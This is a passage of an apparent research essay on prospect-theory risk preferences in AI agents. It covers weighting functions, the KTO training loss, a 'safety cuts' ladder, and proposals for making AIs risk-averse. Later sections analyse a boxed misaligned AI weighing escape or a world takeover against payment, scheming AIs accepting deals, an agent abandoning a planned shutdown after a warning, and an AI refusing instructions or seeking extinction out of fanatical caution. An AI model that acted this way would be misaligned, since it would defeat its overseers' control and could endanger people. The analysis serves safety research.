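The best policy may also require the agent to remember its past rewards. Suppose an agent with the 1992 utilities and undistorted probabilities reaches its last step, where it may bet $50 on a fair coin. If it is $50 ahead, stopping has a utility of 31.3 and betting 28.8, so it stops. If it is $50 behind, stopping has a disutility of 70.4 and betting 64.7, so it bets. The state of the world is the same in both cases, so the agent needs a record of its past rewards to choose between stopping and betting.

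Lepel and Barakat prove that the agent can rely on the current state, the number of steps taken and the running total of rewards instead of its full history. Under expected utility, an agent with an exponential utility function doesn't need the running total, but with probability weighting even this agent may need more than the state and the number of steps.

### Rare catastrophes are hard to learn about

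A learner usually has to estimate the CPT value of a policy from simulated runs. Prashanth and colleagues sort the results and apply the weighting function to the observed frequencies, so the worst of n runs gets a weight of w−(1/n).

Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, with u−(x) = x^0.88 and w−(p) = p^0.69. The true weighted disutility is 13.8. In 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that the loss never occurs, which makes the estimate zero. If it occurs once, the estimate is about 331, roughly 24 times the true value.

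Prashanth and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of runs needed for a given accuracy when utilities are bounded. If the weighting function has a finite slope everywhere, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. If the function behaves like p^c near zero, with c below 1, the bound grows by a factor of 10^(2/c), which is about 790 for the Tversky–Kahneman loss function and 1,900 for the gain function. The bound does not cover the Prelec function, which falls to zero more slowly than any power of p.

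With disutility x^0.88, a power weighting function satisfies the near-zero condition with a margin only if its exponent is below 0.88. Estimating a policy's value takes extra samples under every such function, because of the same steepness that gives the investor an optimal policy.

The usual technical remedy removes that steepness. Lepel and Barakat adjust the policy using the slope of the weighting function, which is infinite at zero for both the Tversky–Kahneman and Prelec functions. Their guarantees therefore cover smoothed versions, which they make by cutting a short piece off each end of the curve and stretching the rest to fill the interval from 0 to 1. The smoothed function has a finite slope at zero, so if disutility grows more slowly than the loss, it fails the near-zero condition even when the original satisfied it. An optimum still exists in a finite decision process, but it may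 now involve much rarer and larger losses.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

Even an agent that has found the best policy may abandon it, as in the earlier insurance example. A CPT learner's weights depend on what might have happened instead, so its best action at each point can depend on that too. It therefore can't work backwards from the last step, as an ordinary learner can.

Suppose an AI agent runs a process that has a 10% chance of triggering a warning. After a warning, carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while shutting down avoids it. The disaster has a disutility of 100 and the shutdown a disutility of 20. The agent uses the Tversky–Kahneman loss weights, which are 0.170 at 10% and 0.0397 at 1%.

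At the start, planning to shut down after a warning has a weighted disutility of 0.170 × 20, or 3.4, and planning to carry on has a weighted disutility of 0.0397 × 100, or about 4.0, so the agent plans to shut down. When the warning comes, shutting down has a certain disutility of 20 and carrying on has a weighted disutility of only 17, so an agent that recalculates carries on. Without probability weighting, the agent would have planned to carry on from the start, and its operators would at least have known what to expect.

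Gambling gives a more extreme example. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) describes a prospect-theory agent that enters a casino with one strategy and wants to switch to another once play begins. Typically it plans to leave if it is losing and stay if it is winning, then does the reverse. Ebert and Strack prove in *Until the Bitter End* that an agent unaware of this tendency may never stop gambling.

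The argument starts from small, lopsided bets. Suppose each dollar gained adds one unit of utility, each dollar lost subtracts 2.25, and the agent uses the 1992 probability weights. A 5% chance of winning $19 against a 95% chance of losing $1 is then worth 2.50 − 1.91, or about 0.59. The agent can create this bet from a fair game by playing until it is $19 ahead or $1 behind. If it loses the dollar and now measures gains and losses from its new wealth, the same plan looks attractive again. The agent never stops playing, although it always intends to stop soon.

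The general theorem holds for any reference point and even for games that lose money on average, where the agent almost surely goes bankrupt. It applies only if the agent overweights unlikely gains and underweights likely losses strongly enough relative to its loss aversion. A ceiling on the utility of gains doesn't prevent the result, because the bets can be arbitrarily small. The theorem doesn't apply to a loss-averse agent that overweights rare losses but leaves gains undistorted, though such an agent can still reverse its plans.

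Ebert and Strack regard endless gambling as an unrealistic prediction about people. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) finds that a naive agent may stop voluntarily if it can also choose randomised strategies. For an AI system, a simpler solution is to learn a complete policy in advance and follow it without recalculating. The agents in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) instead learn the payoffs of their strategies in the ordinary way and apply prospect theory to these estimates when they choose a move.

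### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization has no probability weights

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a widely known method of training language models, takes its name from prospect theory. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024), which proposed the method, notes that prospect theory has both a value function and a weighting function. The method uses only the value function.

Each example has an output labelled desirable or undesirable. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving that output to a reference model's. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss as λ_D·(1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for a desirable output and λ_U·σ(β(r − z₀)) for an undesirable one, where z₀ is a reference point, σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and β controls its steepness. λ_D and λ_U set the relative importance of the two kinds of example, and no part of the formula distorts probabilities.

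The formula also limits the penalty for any single bad output to λ_U, so a slightly unhelpful answer and a dangerous one have the same maximum penalty if both are labeled "undesirable".

*Humanline* (2025) restores the missing part of the theory by sampling outputs from the distribution that people would perceive, including the way they distort small probabilities. But these are the probabilities of a model producing particular outputs, while the near-zero condition concerns the probabilities of losses in the world. Neither training method therefore shows whether the resulting model would satisfy the condition.

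### A ladder of safety cuts

The investor's problem arises in a market where stakes are unlimited, ever rarer events are available, the terms improve as the events become rarer, and disutility grows slowly with the size of the loss. An AI agent may face choices with none of these features. The example below has all four, so that we can see what happens when one is missing.

An agent may make one of an endless series of safety cuts. Cut n has a benefit of 1 − 2^(−n), which never reaches 1, and leaves a probability of 10^(−n) of losing 10^n dollars. The expected loss is one dollar for every cut. For simplicity, the benefit counts in full, although the agent is only nearly certain to enjoy it. The value of cut n is

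1 − 2^(−n) − 0.1·w−(10^(−n))·u−(10^n)

The table uses u−(x) = x^0.88. The smoothed weights come from Lepel and Barakat's procedure, with a piece of length 0.001 removed at each end. In the last column, disutility is capped at 10.

| Cut | Possible loss | No weighting | Weights p^0.69 | Smoothed weights | Weights p^0.69, capped disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
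| 2 | $100 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 3 | $1,000 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 4 | $10,000 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 5 | $100,000 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 6 | $1 million | 0.97 | −0.40 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Without weighting, each cut is better than the one before, and their values approach 1 without reaching it. With the weights p^0.69, the second cut is the best, and the third is only slightly worse. Smoothing the weights barely changes the values of the first two cuts, but it removes the optimum. Like the investor with bounded losses, the capped agent has no best choice under any continuous weighting function.

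If the series stops at the sixth cut, every agent in the table has a best choice, but for three of the four it is the sixth cut, which risks $1 million. If the series continued to the twelfth, the same three would choose the twelfth and risk $1 trillion, while the agent with the original power weights would stay at the second. An AI agent with a finite list of actions has a best one, so the useful question is how its choice changes as the list grows.

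A lower limit on the probability the agent assigns to a disaster can also produce a best cut. Suppose the agent is never confident enough to put that probability below one in a million. From the seventh cut on, the possible loss keeps growing while its probability stays at one in a million. The agent without probability weighting then stops at the sixth cut, because the value of the seventh is only 0.85.

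The assumption about terms may be the least realistic. On this ladder, a larger benefit comes with a less likely disaster, whereas removing a safeguard usually makes an accident more likely. Replacing many separate backups with a single shared one might fit this pattern, if failures became rarer but much larger. If the cuts instead accumulate, so that an agent making the sixth cut also bears the risks of the first five, the agent without weighting stops after the fifth, because the sixth would add 0.016 to the benefit and 0.019 to the disutility.

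Steeper disutility also produces a best cut. With u−(x) = x^1.1 and no weighting, the fourth cut is best, with a value of 0.69. An agent that counts expected dollars of damage is a borderline case. Its disutility is 0.1 for every cut, so it always prefers the next one.

The theorem of Rásonyi and Rodrigues does not cover this ladder, which has no prices or trading. The results above follow from the formula alone. On the ladder, a best cut exists whenever the product w−(p)·u−(1/p) grows without limit, but in the market the investor can sometimes get around a slowly growing product by promising less. Neither result shows that a deployed AI agent faces choices of this kind, which an evaluator would have to establish separately.

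Caution alone does not show that an agent overweights rare losses. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies agents that maximise ordinary expected reward, with linear rewards and no probability weighting, in environments with a catastrophic state. Close to catastrophe, such an agent plays safe in a growing environment, even when the risky action has the higher immediate expected value, but gambles in a declining one. Both choices come from what the agent can expect later, so a tester who saw only the cautious choice might wrongly attribute it to overweighting.

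### Rare enormous payoffs

The opposite danger is that an agent stakes everything on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Reversing the ladder shows why this danger needs separate treatment. Suppose option n gives a probability of 10^(−n) of gaining 10^n dollars. With u+(x) = x^0.88 and w+(p) = p^0.61, the value of option n is 10^(0.27n), which is 1.9 for the first option, 6.5 for the third and 42 for the sixth. The agent always prefers a longer shot, and the supremum of these values is infinite.

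The steep weighting causes the problem here. Without it, the values are 0.76, 0.44 and 0.19, and the agent chooses the first option. Capping the utility of gains also solves the problem, even if the weights stay steep. If no gain can have a utility above 1, the sixth option is worth at most 0.0002, compared with about 0.25 for the first.

A designer who uses one weighting function for both gains and losses may therefore have to choose between the two dangers. The agents in *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) have a single weighting function and linear utility for both gains and losses. If such agents faced unlimited stakes, they would chase long shots if the function overweighted small probabilities, and accept rare disasters if it underweighted them. A designer can avoid this conflict by using separate functions for gains and losses, or by putting a ceiling on gains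 alone.

Copying human preferences carries a similar risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compares ways for robots to infer people's preferences from their choices between uncertain outcomes. A learner that assumes expected utility can confuse what people value with how they weight uncertainty, which is a good reason to model the weighting. The paper's simulated users have the 1992 parameters, including unbounded utility for gains. This is harmless if the robot's possible outcomes are limited, but an agent that applied the same preferences to unlimited gains would pursue ever larger gains at ever smaller probabilities.

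Sampling may hide an infinite CPT value. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of a gain whose utility exceeds z with probability 1/z², for z of at least 1, with the weighting function p^(1/3). The expected utility is 2, but the CPT value is infinite. Any finite sample gives a finite estimate, which tends to grow by roughly half with each tenfold increase in the sample. A developer who tried only one sample size could easily miss this growth.

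### Training AIs to be risk-averse

For a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, the most important enormous payoff might be control of the world. Salamon's *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique* presents an early proposal for this case, which Carl Shulman mostly developed. An AI confined to a box believes that an escape attempt has an 80% chance of winning it the universe and a 20% chance of ending in shutdown. It could instead cooperate and receive a reward. If its utility flattens out quickly enough, the AI prefers a modest reward to the gamble.

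Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops this idea in detail. It recommends training AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion, with utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including expected future payments. Suppose α = 0.01, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Because utility never exceeds 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5, however much the AI would win. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, cooperation is worth 0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) for a payment of x. About $394 is enough to make cooperation better. A risk-neutral AI with the same 50% chance would demand more than half the universe.

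Forethought prefers this function to probability weighting for several reasons. An agent that uses it maximises expected utility and so avoids the usual money pumps. Its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth, so it wouldn't become bolder as it accumulated payments. Trainers could also reward the right choices without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is.

Because of the ceiling, no payment is large enough to dissuade an AI that sees a 99.9% chance of rebelling successfully and a 99% chance of being paid. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to make deals with earlier, less confident systems, which could reveal their misalignment and help with safety research. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the world might then get no warning shots, since AIs would rebel only when they were almost sure to win. The reply was that an AI that proved its misalignment in exchange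 for payment would serve as a warning without doing any damage.

Too much risk aversion also causes problems. With a high enough α, an AI would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than accept a 51% chance of $394. Someone in an online discussion of the proposal, *risk averse ais*, worried that a scheming AI might become so cautious that it never accepted a deal. An author replied that a risk-averse schemer should be easy to win over with, say, $1,000 and few conditions. A much lower α would still give some protection, but at α = 0.000001 the AI is close to risk-neutral about sums of around $1,000, and the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million.

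Developers can train an AI only on small gambles, and the attitude to risk it learns may not extend to a real chance of taking over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training a small language model to choose cautiously at low stakes and then offering it astronomical ones. Before training, the model chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", 2% of the time. After training, it did so between 39% and about 70% of the time, depending on the method, at stakes 98 orders of magnitude larger than those it was trained on. That is substantial generalisation, but the best-trained model still failed to cooperate about 30% of the time, and the gambles were hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

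Forethought does not discuss the near-zero condition, but we can apply it to the recommended utility function. If the AI could go into unlimited debt, its disutility for a loss of x would grow like e^(αx) − 1, far faster than the loss. With α = 0.01 and no probability weighting, the AI would choose the second safety cut, worth 0.75, and reject the third, worth −1.3. Constant absolute risk aversion therefore combines a ceiling on the utility of gains with steep disutility for losses, as an optimal policy in the investor's market requires.

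In practice, an AI would not go into debt. The worst outcome in Forethought's examples is $0, so an AI with $394 can lose only $394. This loss has a disutility of about 50 on the same scale as the AI's gains, and no accident can make the AI lose more, even if it costs other people $1 trillion. The AI is therefore in the same position as the capped agent on the ladder, and would choose the last cut available.

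Better-designed payments cannot fully solve this. Forethought points out that an employer can use suitable bonuses to get a risk-averse trader to take the right risks with the firm's money, and suggests doing the same for AIs. But a scheme that can only withhold payment has a maximum penalty, and that penalty deters the AI less as the accident becomes rarer. Payments can discourage accidents of moderate probability, but the AI would need some other reason to avoid the rarest ones.

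One such reason would be that the AI cares about human welfare for its own sake. Forethought warns that this could be dangerous if the AI is also extremely risk-averse. The AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. This is fanaticism about losses, which any investor with an optimal policy in the continuous-time market must also have.

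Paying the AI would reduce the problem somewhat, because it could spend the money to make a catastrophe less severe. If it expects to do so in half of all catastrophes, it can accept an instruction that doubles their probability, since the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe stays the same. If it expects to do so in 90% of them, it can accept a tenfold increase. But when the original risk is very small, an ordinary instruction might raise it a thousandfold, and the AI would then need to be 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its payment.

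Forethought therefore advises against combining constant absolute risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. It prefers AIs that follow instructions within fixed limits, so that causing a catastrophe would be an extreme act of disobedience. Such an AI would have little reason to take drastic action against remote dangers, but it would guard against rare accidents that harm other people only as far as its instructions and limits required.
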